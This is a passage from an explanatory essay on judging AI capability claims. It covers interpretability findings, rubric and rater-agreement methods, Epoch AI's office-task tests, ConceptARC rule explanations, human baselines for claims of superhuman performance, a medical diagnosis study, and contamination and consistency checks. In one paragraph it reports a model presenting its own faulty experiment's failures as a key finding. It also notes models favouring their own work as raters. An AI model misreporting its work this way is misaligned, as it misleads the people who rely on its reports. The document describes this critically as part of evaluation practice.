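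Neel Nanda and colleagues took such a network apart in 2023 and found that it added numbers by rotating around a circle. To add a and b on a clock with p numbers, it represented each one by its sine and cosine at a few frequencies w, and combined them using the identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).

This works for every pair of numbers, including pairs missing from the training data. Removing the few frequencies the network relied on made it fail, while removing the others did no harm.

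The circular method developed gradually while the network was still failing on new sums. The score jumped only once training had cleared away the memorised answers that were masking the method, so someone who tracked only the score would have dated the change too late. The timing matched more closely in the copying tasks described earlier, where an ability appeared just as the network learned an attention pattern.

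Clock arithmetic is a clear example of a network replacing stored answers with a compact rule. But it is a single narrow task, so it doesn't show a rule being reused across many kinds of problem, as emergent intelligence would require.

### Readable neurons in large models

Large language models are much harder to take apart. Each neuron is a simple unit that, when active, adds a fixed pattern to the network's running calculation. For years, most researchers thought that individual neurons mixed unrelated concepts because a network has to store more concepts than it has neurons. They therefore trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to separate the mixture into cleaner features. Anthropic's finding that only an enormous causal graph could describe its model comes from this general kind of work.

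Several results from 2026 suggest that neurons are easier to read than researchers had thought. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported that explanations using neurons needed no more parts than explanations using sparse autoencoder features. In October, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) argued that researchers had misread the classic examples of neurons that seem to respond to unrelated things. One such neuron, in an image network, responded to both cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*, Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape common to both.

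Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, but later work supports parts of it. Neurons can be active in a positive or a negative direction, and Cammarata estimates that about 90% of these directions have one main job. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. A neuron can do the same job in texts on unrelated subjects. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" both when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel.

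There is also evidence from interventions. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons' output patterns to steer models' behaviour, and this worked about as well as methods that need extra training.

Even if each neuron is easy to interpret, the mechanism as a whole may still not be compact. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, even though most of those neurons represent something related to the fact. A model made of millions of readable, specialised neurons would fit Kilov's archipelago of experts at least as well as it fits Krakauer and colleagues' idea of intelligence.

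Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measure size more directly in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. For each token, they kept only the most active neurons in an open model and switched off the rest. They could switch off about 92% of the neurons they tested while raising the model's loss by only 2.9%, according to *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026). But the neurons that matter can change from one token to the next, so a model that uses few neurons at a time may still need nearly all of them over a whole conversation.

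inneratom-ai repeated the measurement on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the smallest model needed 37.9% of its neurons on each token and the largest needed 21.5%. The number of neurons went the other way, with the largest model needing about twenty times as many as the smallest. Larger models are therefore more compact as a share of their size and less compact in absolute terms. The comparison is slightly unfair to them, because 2.9% of a lower loss is a smaller allowance.

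Anthropic announced a finding in July 2026 that comes closer to what Krakauer and colleagues are looking for. According to Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, Claude has a small set of representations that it can report on, control and reason with, alongside a much larger amount of automatic processing. If the same small set also carried ideas from one subject to another, it would be a good candidate for the compact concepts in Krakauer and colleagues' definition. The amount of automatic processing would still count against the claim that the model does more with less.

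Some researchers doubt that readable neurons change much. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University described Cammarata's essay as little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a top model's workings. That figure can't be exact without a way to count what there is to understand, but identifying what a neuron does is still far from explaining how a model solves a problem.

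### Limits of probes and edits

A probe can find information that the network doesn't use, as it did in the untrained Othello network. It can also miss information that is there, as it did with the black-and-white labels. Liu and colleagues add that researchers have to know what they are looking for before they can build a probe. This is manageable for a board game or gravity, whose rules people already know, but it is a serious obstacle to showing that a model has formed a concept of its own.

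Editing the network's activity gives better evidence, but an edit can change more than the intended variable or push the network into a state it would never reach on its own. A good experiment includes a control edit of similar size that should have no effect on the answer. Singh and colleagues made a similar comparison between one pattern of discs and another.

The clearest results also come from very small systems. Othello-GPT has 25 million parameters and one task, while a large language model has thousands of times as many parameters and has to handle most of what people write about. The larger model may have room for many more special cases, or the variety of its tasks may push it harder to share concepts between them. We can't tell from the small experiments which effect is stronger. Outsiders can study open models of intermediate size, but testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets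 Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the companies knows whether the methods work on commercial models whose designs are secret.

Finally, researchers have no agreed way to measure how compact a frontier model's mechanisms are. They could count the neurons needed for each token, the neurons needed over a whole task, or the variables that control an answer, or they could measure the length of the shortest accurate description. The Gemma results show that even a count and a percentage of the same neurons can lead to opposite conclusions. Researchers who claim that a model has compact internal structure should therefore state which measure they used, how much accuracy the simplified description preserves and which tasks it covers. For the inverse-square example, the most relevant number would be how many of the variables that control answers about gravity also control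 answers about sound and light.

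## Reading the work as well as the score

Outsiders can't examine the internal activity of a closed commercial model, but they can read its output. Reading can show that a right answer was a lucky guess, or that a wrong answer contained a good idea. Such qualitative evidence has a poor reputation because people often collect it by keeping the outputs that impressed them.

### GPT-4 and the unicorn

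The best-known attempt to judge a language model this way is *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, which Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research published in March 2023. They made up tasks to test an early version of GPT-4 while OpenAI was still developing it. They asked for a proof, with every line rhyming, that there are infinitely many primes, and for a stable way to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. Three times over a month, they also asked for a drawing of a unicorn in TikZ, a programming language for diagrams, and the drawings became more sophisticated as OpenAI refined the model.

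Bubeck and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 could reasonably be called an early, incomplete form of AGI. They preferred tasks they invented to benchmarks, partly because they didn't know what was in the training data, so GPT-4 might have seen any published test. They also wanted to study the breadth of its abilities, and thought curious people could learn more about this by inventing new tasks, as psychologists do, than by using a fixed set of questions. They admitted that their approach was subjective and informal.

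Testing a model interactively allows follow-up questions that a fixed benchmark doesn't. "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" describes removing the horn from GPT-4's code for a unicorn and asking the model to put it back. GPT-4 drew the horn in the right place. It might have based much of its first drawing on something in its training data, but it is unlikely to have seen that code with the horn missing.

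The main criticism was that nobody could count or reproduce the results. A model that succeeds at a task one time in ten has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts, and a reader who sees only the success can't tell the model from one that never fails. Other researchers couldn't rerun the tests, because OpenAI trained the model further before launch and never released the version tested.

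Later that year, *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (Mitchell, 2023) reported results that others could count, using ConceptARC, a collection of puzzles about simple ideas such as "inside and outside". GPT-4 did much worse than people, and GPT-4V, which can see images, did worse than the text-only version. These results don't refute the examples in *Sparks*, which came from different tasks. Together, the two studies suggest that it makes sense to probe freely first, to find out what might be true, and then collect evidence systematically to find out how often it is.

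### Choosing and grading the outputs

Testers should write the rubric, the list of things a good answer must contain, before they read any outputs. Otherwise they will tend to reward whatever the most striking answer did. For the rhyming proof, the rubric could ask separately whether each step follows from the last, whether the proof covers every case and whether each line rhymes. A charming poem with a gap in its logic would then still lose credit for the gap.

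Specific questions also help keep fluent writing from misleading raters. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* argues for more subjective grading of real tasks, but also describes an AI-written post that looked fine on the surface and was wrong in many ways. A rubric item such as "every figure matches its source" makes raters check the figures, while "well argued" invites them to reward fluency. Testers can also include a few outputs with known mistakes and report how many the raters caught.

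The sample should include outputs chosen at random as well as outputs that someone found interesting. The interesting ones are the best place to look for a rare ability or an odd failure, but only the random ones can be used to estimate rates, so results from the two groups should be reported separately. Small random samples still give imprecise estimates. If raters find no serious errors in 30 random outputs, the true error rate could still be nearly 10%.

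Raters shouldn't know which system produced which output, since someone who expects a new model to be better will probably read it more generously. Even with the names removed, the outputs may reveal their source. In one study that compared explanations by people and by models, the human ones often began with phrases like "Press the Copy button", because the participants had used an editing tool. Testers need to remove such clues, and could ask raters at the end to guess the source of each output, since guesses much better than chance would mean the raters weren't blind.

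Testers should publish the full transcripts, including the prompts and failed attempts, along with the model version, the harness settings and each rater's marks. A reader who disagrees with the rubric can then apply a different one.

### Measuring agreement between raters

At least two people should grade each output, or at least a random subset, without consulting each other. Suppose two raters each pass 50 of 100 outputs, with these results:

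| | Rater B passes | Rater B fails |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A passes | 40 | 10 |
| Rater A fails | 10 | 40 |

They agree on 80 cases. But two people who tossed coins would also agree on about half, so 80% makes their agreement look better than it is. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The chance that both would pass an output if they were guessing is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the chance that both would fail it is also 0.25. Chance agreement is therefore 0.5, and

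κ = (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

The raters' agreement is 60% of the way from chance to perfect. Both report a pass rate of 50%, so comparing only their totals would miss the 20 outputs on which they disagree.

The same 80% agreement can be much worse when nearly everything passes. If each rater passes 90 of 100 outputs and they agree on 80, then all 80 agreements are passes. Chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, which makes kappa about −0.11. Their marks would be useless for finding bad outputs because they never agree on which outputs fail.

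*Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) compared explanations by people and models. To measure agreement, four raters independently classified 192 explanations. Pairs of raters agreed on 84.8% of them on average, with a mean kappa of 0.70. For the full dataset, one person classified each explanation, a second reviewed it, and the team discussed disagreements to reach a consensus. Discussion can correct mistakes, but the final labels don't show how often raters would disagree when working independently, so the team needed the separate test.

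A high kappa doesn't mean the raters are right, because a polished but wrong answer may fool both of them. Low agreement may mean that the rubric is vague or that experts disagree about what good work looks like, and reading the disputed cases usually shows which.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI grades models by hand on tasks from its own office. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports results for six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which are roughly tied at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the office tasks, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task, although two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

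Epoch AI ran an earlier round in October, with Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra as the leading models. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, that round had 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model got its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would. It had one attempt per task and no human help.

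The score is the share of items a model's work met on the rubric Epoch AI would use for an employee. The two leading models each scored 65% in October. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) points out that this doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to doing the job. They may have met the easier items, and Epoch AI would have rejected each of these pieces of work or sent it back for revision. The percentage is useful for comparing models, while an employer can use the pass rate to judge whether someone still has to check and repair the work.

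The faults in the work are more informative than either number. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. Someone who read only the report could easily have found this result interesting, and a rater would have needed to see the experiment's settings to spot the mistake. Fable 5.1, given many examples of Epoch AI's house style, produced a chart so crowded that it was hard to read.

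In November, Hong found that models doing research tasks reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the most important findings. A model with these habits could still do well on questions with known answers, which may be why the index didn't separate the two leaders. The faults also give evidence about intelligence that a total score can't, since a model has to question its own work to notice that a surprising result comes from a faulty setup.

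The 17-point gap is less certain than it looks, though. If the difference between two models has a standard deviation of about 25 points across tasks, its average over the October round's 11 tasks would have a standard error of about 7.5 points, and a gap of 17 would only just be distinguishable from chance. With a single attempt per task, each score also depends partly on luck. All the tasks also come from one small research organisation and reflect its idea of a good chart.

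The finding that no model met the standard on any task also depends partly on how Epoch AI chooses its tasks. Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task from the October set because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If testers keep removing the tasks that models master, models will always look unready on the tasks that remain. A report should therefore list the retired tasks as well as the current ones.

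The Remote Labor Index covers a wider range of work and uses a different method. As the Center for AI Safety explains in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, human evaluators compare each AI result with what a paid professional produced for the same freelance project, in fields from architecture to animation. The score is the percentage of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index was launched in 2025, and Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November 2026. This doesn't contradict Epoch AI's result, because the tasks and standards differ. Comparing two pieces of work is easier than grading one against a long rubric, and it works in fields where nobody can list everything that makes a design good, but it gives less information about what went wrong.

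Both methods take a lot of skilled people's time. Testers can save some of it by having non-specialists check simple items, such as whether a file opens, and having a second expert grade only a random subset. For example, Beger and colleagues measured agreement on explanations from 48 of their 480 puzzles.

Hong found that AI models preferred their own output to better human work, so a model would be a poor rater of whether its own work matched an employee's. Testers who use an AI rater instead of experts should measure its agreement with experts on a random sample, separately for human work and for each system's work, because the overall kappa could be high even if the AI rater consistently favoured one source.

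### Asking for the rule behind an answer

Puzzles with a single right answer don't need a rater to mark them, but reading a model's work can still change how we interpret its score. Beger, Mitchell and colleagues gave three models the 480 ConceptARC puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The researchers asked each model for both the finished grid and the rule in words, then compared the results with data from people who had solved the same puzzles.

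They sorted the rules into those that captured the idea the puzzle's designers intended, those that fitted the examples in some unintended way, and those that didn't fit the examples. In one puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects, and a person wrote almost exactly that. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which received the grids as numbers with a digit for each colour, proposed sorting the shapes by size and then by colour number, and removing the first two. This rule worked on the examples but gave the wrong answer on the new grid.

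An unintended rule can also give the right answer. Another puzzle asks for the colour in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4 proposed finding the colours that appear least often and taking the one with the second-lowest number, which happened to give the correct answer. Someone who saw only the score would credit the model with finding the middle.

The table compares the share of puzzles a model answered correctly with the share on which it stated the intended rule, whether or not its grid was right. The models could use Python in every case.

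| Model | Grids shown as | Correct grids | Intended rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Numbers | 75.6% | 57.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Numbers | 55.0% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Numbers | 60.4% | 46.0% |
| o3 | Images | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Images | 6.9% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Images | 5.8% | 23.5% |

When the grids were presented as numbers, accuracy overstated how often OpenAI's o3 and Gemini had grasped the intended idea. People got 73% of the grids right and o3 did slightly better, but about 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule. o3's accuracy was more than 20 points higher than Claude's, yet the two stated the intended rule about equally often. Claude was more likely to state the intended rule but get the grid wrong.

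With images, accuracy understated how well all three models grasped the rules. Gemini stated the intended rule four times as often as it produced the right grid. In many of the failures, the models misjudged the size of the grid or put an object slightly out of place. Beger and colleagues found visual errors of this kind in 49% of o3's answers and 77% of Gemini's.

Reading the answers also exposed a problem with the marking. Claude scored 60.2% when it worked from numbers without Python, but it often wrote the right grid in the wrong format, such as with brackets around the rows. Accepting these answers raised its score to 72.5%, a larger change than many of the differences between models that companies advertise.

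The comparison with people is weaker. Only about 7% of people's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, but the raters couldn't classify another 19%, mostly because the explanations were unclear or missing. If all of those grids came from such rules, the human figure would be 26%, almost the same as o3's 27%. That is unlikely, but the true gap could be much smaller than 20 points. The researchers also had no explanations from people who got the grid wrong. And people saw pictures, while the models in this comparison saw numbers, so colour codes were an obvious thing for the models to try. Nobody has tested whether people given only the numbers would take the same shortcuts.

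These rules all come from a time when o3 was among the best models, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones, but the method still applies. Anyone repeating it should run each puzzle several times, because a single transcript is poor evidence of how a model solves a given puzzle. When Beger and colleagues ran 48 puzzles three times, the overall percentages barely changed, but a model's rule fell into the same category all three times in only about 55% of cases.

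### Whether the stated rule is the real one

A model's explanation may not describe what produced its answer. Beger and colleagues found that the stated rule matched the model's grid in 92% to 98% of cases, even when the grid was wrong. This rules out explanations unrelated to the answer, but a model could still find the answer in some other way and then write a rule to fit it, as people sometimes do.

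A stricter test would use new grids chosen so that the possible rules give different answers. If Claude picks the middle colour by counting how often each colour appears, then changing the counts without changing the middle colour should change its answer. Existing test grids don't always separate the rules. In one puzzle about overlapping shapes, Claude looked for the colour that filled its area least densely instead of the shape at the bottom of the pile, and this shortcut would have worked on all the designers' test grids.

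Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues made a larger test of this kind possible with *ConceptARC at Scale* (2026), which describes a program that generates new puzzles similar to the originals. They used it to make 1,600 puzzles with ten test grids each, checked them by hand, and corrected the 6.2% that were inconsistent or ambiguous. An independent rater who saw only the puzzles named the intended concept for 96.75% of them, which is good evidence that the concepts are recognisable.

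Of the models tested, all of which have public parameters, Qwen3.5-27B did best, getting 63.5% of the individual grids right. But every model solved all ten grids on fewer than 24% of the puzzles. If Qwen3.5-27B had applied the right rule perfectly on some puzzles and failed every grid on the rest, it would have solved all ten grids on about 63% of the puzzles. With an independent 63.5% chance on every grid, it would have done so on about 1%. The actual result falls between these figures, which fits a model that has a reliable rule for some puzzles and a partly successful shortcut for others.

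Careless mistakes would also lower the stricter score, because one wrong cell fails the whole puzzle, just as one wrong digit fails a sum under exact-match scoring. Reading the failed grids would help distinguish careless mistakes from wrong rules, because a careless mistake usually spoils a few cells, while a wrong rule changes the grid systematically.

Mondorf and colleagues also looked at the models' internal activity and found that the models grouped puzzles mainly by the operation required, such as moving, removing or recolouring an object, and much less by concepts such as "inside and outside". The grouping held across puzzles with quite different rules, so the models do seem to represent something general, though it may not be the idea the puzzles were designed to test. Altering these representations, as with the board in Othello-GPT, would test whether the models rely on them.

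## Judging a claim of superhuman performance

"Superhuman" has no fixed meaning, so before looking at the scores we should ask whom the system beat, at what, and under which conditions. For example, OpenAI's o3 did slightly better than people on the ConceptARC puzzles, but it would be odd to call o3 superhuman on that evidence, because the people weren't chosen for their skill at puzzles and worked under different conditions from o3.

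The choice of opponent can change the verdict completely:

| Opponent | What a win shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Average people | The system does the task better than most people would | Adults chosen at random, solving puzzles |
| Trained professionals | It does the task better than people who are paid to do it | Family doctors making a diagnosis |
| The best individual | It does better than any one person can | Garry Kasparov, who lost to IBM's Deep Blue at chess in 1997 |
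| The best team with tools | It does better than people can by any means they now have | A hospital's specialists, with scans, records and each other's advice |

### Beginners and record holders at Atari

In 2015, DeepMind published a program called DQN that learned to play 49 games for the Atari 2600 console. The researchers compared it with a professional games tester who had practised each game for about two hours, using the formula

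normalised score = (program − random play) / (human − random play).

At Breakout, random play scored 1.7 points, the tester 31.8 and DQN 401.2, so DQN's normalised score was 1,327%.

Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde objected in 2019 that this kind of baseline was closer to a beginner's standard, and replaced it with world records. The Breakout record is 864 points, and using it in the formula cuts DQN's result to 46% for the same game score. The researchers also found that even the best programs of 2019 were well short of the record on most games.

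The human record isn't a perfectly fair baseline either, because DQN's test games ended after five minutes, while some players took hours to set their records. Toromanoff and colleagues therefore also argued for removing the time limit.

### Faults in the claims about language

Language researchers had a similar problem by 2023. The best systems had beaten the human baseline on six of the ten tasks in SuperGLUE, a popular test of English. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) looked at how the benchmark's designers had obtained the human scores.

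On most tasks, systems answered every test question, but people answered only a sample, sometimes as few as 100. On BoolQ, a reading task, those 100 questions were 3% of the test. People scored 89.0% and the best system listed scored 92.4%. With only 100 questions, the human score has a standard error of about 3 points, so chance could easily explain the gap.

The human scores were also calculated differently across tasks, by majority vote among several people on some and by averaging individual scores on another. The choice of method can change the human score by more than the difference between two systems. If five people each have an independent 80% chance of getting a question right, their average score will be about 80%, but their majority vote will be right about 94% of the time.

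Pay ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour, and some designers didn't report it. On one task with unreported pay, people got about 18% of simple true-or-false judgements wrong, which may reflect their motivation more than their ability to read.

Declerck and colleagues also found mistakes in the answer keys. One question asked what affects an object's motion, and the key marked "Mass of the object" as true and "The object's mass" as false. A careful person will lose a point on that question, while a system trained on thousands of similar questions may gain one by picking up the habits of whoever wrote the key. In some datasets, systems could often tell whether a second sentence followed from a first without seeing the first.

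Declerck and colleagues say explicitly that the evidence, given these faults, supports neither the conclusion that the systems were better nor the conclusion that people were. The systems they studied are long out of date, but a newer system's score would be no easier to interpret against the same human baseline.

### What a human baseline needs

In 2025, Kevin Wei, Patricia Paskov and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines, found many shortcomings and published a checklist for reporting such baselines. In the Google DeepMind paper *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) ask for a large sample of people who do the same tasks as the system, with the same instructions, worked examples, answer format and tools. They propose that the sample be demographically representative of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school.

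A representative sample of adults suits a claim about people in general but not one about experts. A sample of 1,000 American adults would include about four doctors, so a system could outperform 99% of the sample at diagnosis and still be worse than most doctors.

An expert baseline can also be too small. *AgentClinic*, a benchmark of simulated medical consultations, reports a score of 62.1% for Claude 3.5 and 54 ± 28.5% for a group of only three physicians. The uncertainty is more than three times the gap between the two scores, so the result doesn't show whether the model was better than doctors.

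The report should also state how much time the people and the system had, and how the people were paid. People who earn money for each question they finish have a reason to hurry, while testers may let a system work on one question for hours. Declerck and colleagues recommend training people properly, paying them more and publishing each person's answers. Readers could then calculate the average, the best score or the majority vote.

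Tools are harder to equalise. If the system can search the web, a test of historical knowledge becomes a test of web searching, and the comparison is meaningless unless people can search too. Burnell and colleagues therefore want human participants to have whatever tools the system is expected to use. They also note that a system may give different answers when it repeats a task, so both its score and the human score need a margin of error.

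### Microsoft's diagnosis study

Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (22 October 2026) announced a study in *Science* of a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO. On very hard cases, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) describe the test in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, an earlier version of the study. They turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations. The doctor or AI system gets two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests before committing to one diagnosis. A language model with the full case file answers the questions, revealing only what the doctor or system asks for. If the file has no result for a test, the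 model invents a plausible one.

Another language model marks each diagnosis from 1 to 5, and 4 or more counts as correct. Doctors checked this marking on 112 diagnoses and agreed with it well (kappa was 0.70 for MAI-DxO's diagnoses and 0.87 for those of human doctors). In four of the five disagreements, the doctors thought the marking model had been too strict. Biased marking is therefore unlikely to explain such a large gap.

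The conditions for the doctors are more open to question. The 2025 comparison group was 21 generalists with a median of 12 years' experience, who weren't allowed to look anything up, partly because the original cases are online. They averaged 19.9%, and the best scored 41%. In the 2026 study, generalists scored 22% without references and 36% with textbooks and internet searches, according to the Korean news report *Better Than a Doctor* (Park, 2026). Allowing references therefore cut the system's advantage from nearly four times the doctors' accuracy to 2.3 times.

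The doctors were also working outside their usual role. Park cites TechCrunch, a technology site, which objected that hospitals give such cases to specialists or teams. Nori and colleagues accept that no single doctor could be expected to master all such cases, and ask whether AI should be compared with individuals or with whole hospital teams. Their study compares doctors working alone with a simulated team. In MAI-DxO, one language model plays five doctors, including one who looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis and one who objects to wasteful tests.

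A panel of real specialists can be much harder to beat. *Conversational Large Language Models for Vestibular Diagnosis in Outpatient Clinics* tested ten models on 227 patients with balance disorders. The two best models were right 69.6% of the time and the majority vote of five specialists was right 63.9% of the time, a difference that chance could explain. We therefore can't assume that a lead over generalists would carry over to specialists. But the study used older models and a different task, so it doesn't show that specialists would match MAI-DxO.

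Two other explanations for the gap are less convincing. The doctors in the 2025 study may have hurried, because they spent about 12 minutes on each case and had been asked to complete as many as they could, but more time would have to quadruple their accuracy to close the gap. MAI-DxO also didn't outperform them by ordering more tests. In one configuration it was right 79.9% of the time at an average cost of $2,396 per case, compared with $2,963 for the doctors' tests and visits.

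Most of the advantage seems to come from the underlying model. OpenAI's o3 alone scored 78.6% in the 2025 study. Adding the simulated panel raised this to 81.9%, and combining several panels raised it to 85.5%. The panel's main benefit was needing fewer expensive tests.

The biggest gap in the evidence is that Nori and colleagues couldn't measure false alarms, because nobody in the journal's cases was healthy or had a trivial complaint. Suppose one patient in 100 has a disease, and a system detects 95% of those cases but wrongly reports the disease in 5% of other patients. Among 10,000 patients, it will correctly identify 95 and give false alarms for 495. Only about one in six of its positive diagnoses will be right, although it would score 95% on a test made up entirely of people with the disease.

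The emergency cases address part of this problem, and on them the gap is 33 points instead of 47. But Park describes them as data from emergency admissions, so they may leave out people the hospital examined and sent home.

The simulation also can't show whether patients would do better. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) makes this point and mentions a planned study that will follow real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Researchers there and at Harvard Medical School had earlier run a study using records of actual emergency patients. An OpenAI model did better overall than two experienced physicians, according to The Public's Radio's *In real world test an AI model did better than ER doctors*. That study is closer to ordinary medicine, but two physicians are a very small comparison group.

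The Microsoft study is strong evidence that MAI-DxO can diagnose difficult published cases in a text simulation far more often than a generalist working alone. Headlines rarely have room for all of those conditions. *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (Fox News, 2026) doesn't mention that the doctors were generalists, and *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) doesn't mention the simulation. Both articles supply some of the missing detail, but someone who read only the headlines would infer a broader claim than the study supports.

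### Checking whether the system has seen the questions

A comparison with people is also unfair if the test's questions or answers were in the system's training data, a problem called contamination. The developer can search the data for them, but outsiders usually have to rely on indirect checks.

Comparing results on older and newer questions is one check for memorization. Nori and colleagues held back the 56 most recent cases, most of which the journal published after the models' training data ended. MAI-DxO did about as well on these as on the older ones, which is good evidence that its accuracy didn't come only from memorizing published diagnoses.

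In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) tried three other checks on questions from MMLU, the multiple-choice exam. They used six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B.

| Check | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | Look for the wording and the right answer of 513 questions in search results | Both found for 13.8% of questions |
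| Rewording | Have GPT-4o rewrite 100 other questions, keeping the right answer the same | Average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 56.4%, and to 54.5% when the question described things instead of naming them |
| Missing text | Hide a wrong option, or a word of the question, and ask the model to restore it | On average, models restored the word or at least half of the option for 72.5% of questions |

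The web search shows that some questions are easy to find online, but not that any model trained on them. The rates for single subjects are also very uncertain. The highest, 66.7% for philosophy, comes from six questions out of nine. Reddy M and Karmakar estimate that contamination adds about 4 points to scores, but they calculated this by multiplying accuracy by the contaminated share and by 0.4, without measuring how much better the models did on contaminated questions.

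The rewording test is more informative because it measures what the models do. Qwen3-235B fell from 83.3% to 68.8% on the indirect questions, which suggests that it relied partly on familiar wording. But indirect questions may also be harder, since the reader first has to work out what they refer to, and nobody tested people on the same questions. GPT-4o's score rose by 8.9 points on paraphrases it had written, so scores may also depend on who wrote the paraphrases. The average drop is also in doubt, because it is 7.0 points in the paper's results by model but 11.5 in its results by subject, and both should summarise the same answers.

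The 72.5% figure is the most striking and the hardest to interpret. Reddy M and Karmakar compare it with random guessing, which would almost never produce the right word. But anyone who knows some biology can complete "Plants make sugar by ____" without having seen the question before. And if three of the options are 2, 4 and 8, it is easy to guess that the hidden one is 16.

DeepSeek-R1's scores look like the result of a technical fault. It scored 29.2% on the original questions, close to the 25% expected from guessing and far below the roughly 91% that DeepSeek had reported for it on the full exam. It also restored none of the hidden words exactly, while the other models restored at least half. Reddy M and Karmakar suggest that the model had stored the meaning of the questions without their wording. It seems more likely that their software couldn't find the answers in the model's long output.

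A better test would include new questions, written after the models' training and similar to the old ones. Testers could then calculate

evidence of memorisation = share restored on public questions − share restored on new questions.

A model that restored 60% of the public questions and 55% of the new ones would mostly be good at guessing, but if it restored only 20% of the new ones, it would almost certainly have seen many of the public ones.

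### When nobody can grade the answer

All these comparisons depend on someone knowing the right answer. If a system is better than every expert, there may be nobody able to mark its work. Sometimes testers can wait for the outcome, or the answer is hard to find but easy to check, such as a proof that a computer can go through line by line. Otherwise, they can look for contradictions in the system's answers.

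Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr proposed testing superhuman models for consistency in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023). One of their examples was a chess engine that plays better than any person. If neither side can castle, mirroring the board left to right doesn't change who is winning, so the engine should evaluate both versions the same way. The researchers found pairs of equivalent positions that it evaluated in opposite ways.

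This reveals a mistake even if nobody knows the true evaluation. If the engine gives equivalent positions winning chances of a and b, and the true chance is v, then

|a − v| + |b − v| ≥ |a − b|.

Evaluations of 0.9 and 0.3 must therefore contain errors adding up to at least 0.6, whatever v is.

Forecasts can be checked in the same way before the outcome is known. The world record time for the 100 metres can only fall, but Fluri and colleagues found that GPT-4's predictions of sports records sometimes went down and then up. The probabilities that something will and won't happen must also add up to 100%. If a forecaster gives a 60% chance that prices will rise and a 50% chance that they won't, then at those odds it would pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if prices rise and 50 cents for one worth $1 if they don't. It would spend $1.10 on two tickets that together are certain to pay exactly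 $1.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues later used this kind of guaranteed loss to measure inconsistency. They found that more consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate. The measure can therefore indicate which forecaster is better before the outcomes are known.

Passing the checks doesn't prove that a system is right. A forecaster that gives every event a 50% chance will pass the test with rising prices, and an engine that calls every position a draw will pass the mirror test, but these consistent answers are useless. A developer could also train a system to pass particular checks without improving its judgement. Failing the checks doesn't show that a system is worse than people, because people contradict themselves too. The chess engine made these mistakes even though it could beat any human player.

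### A profile instead of one number

Calling a system superhuman at one task says nothing about its other abilities. Burnell and colleagues propose comparing systems with people on ten:

| Kind | Abilities |
|---|---|
| Basic | Perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking), executive functions such as planning |
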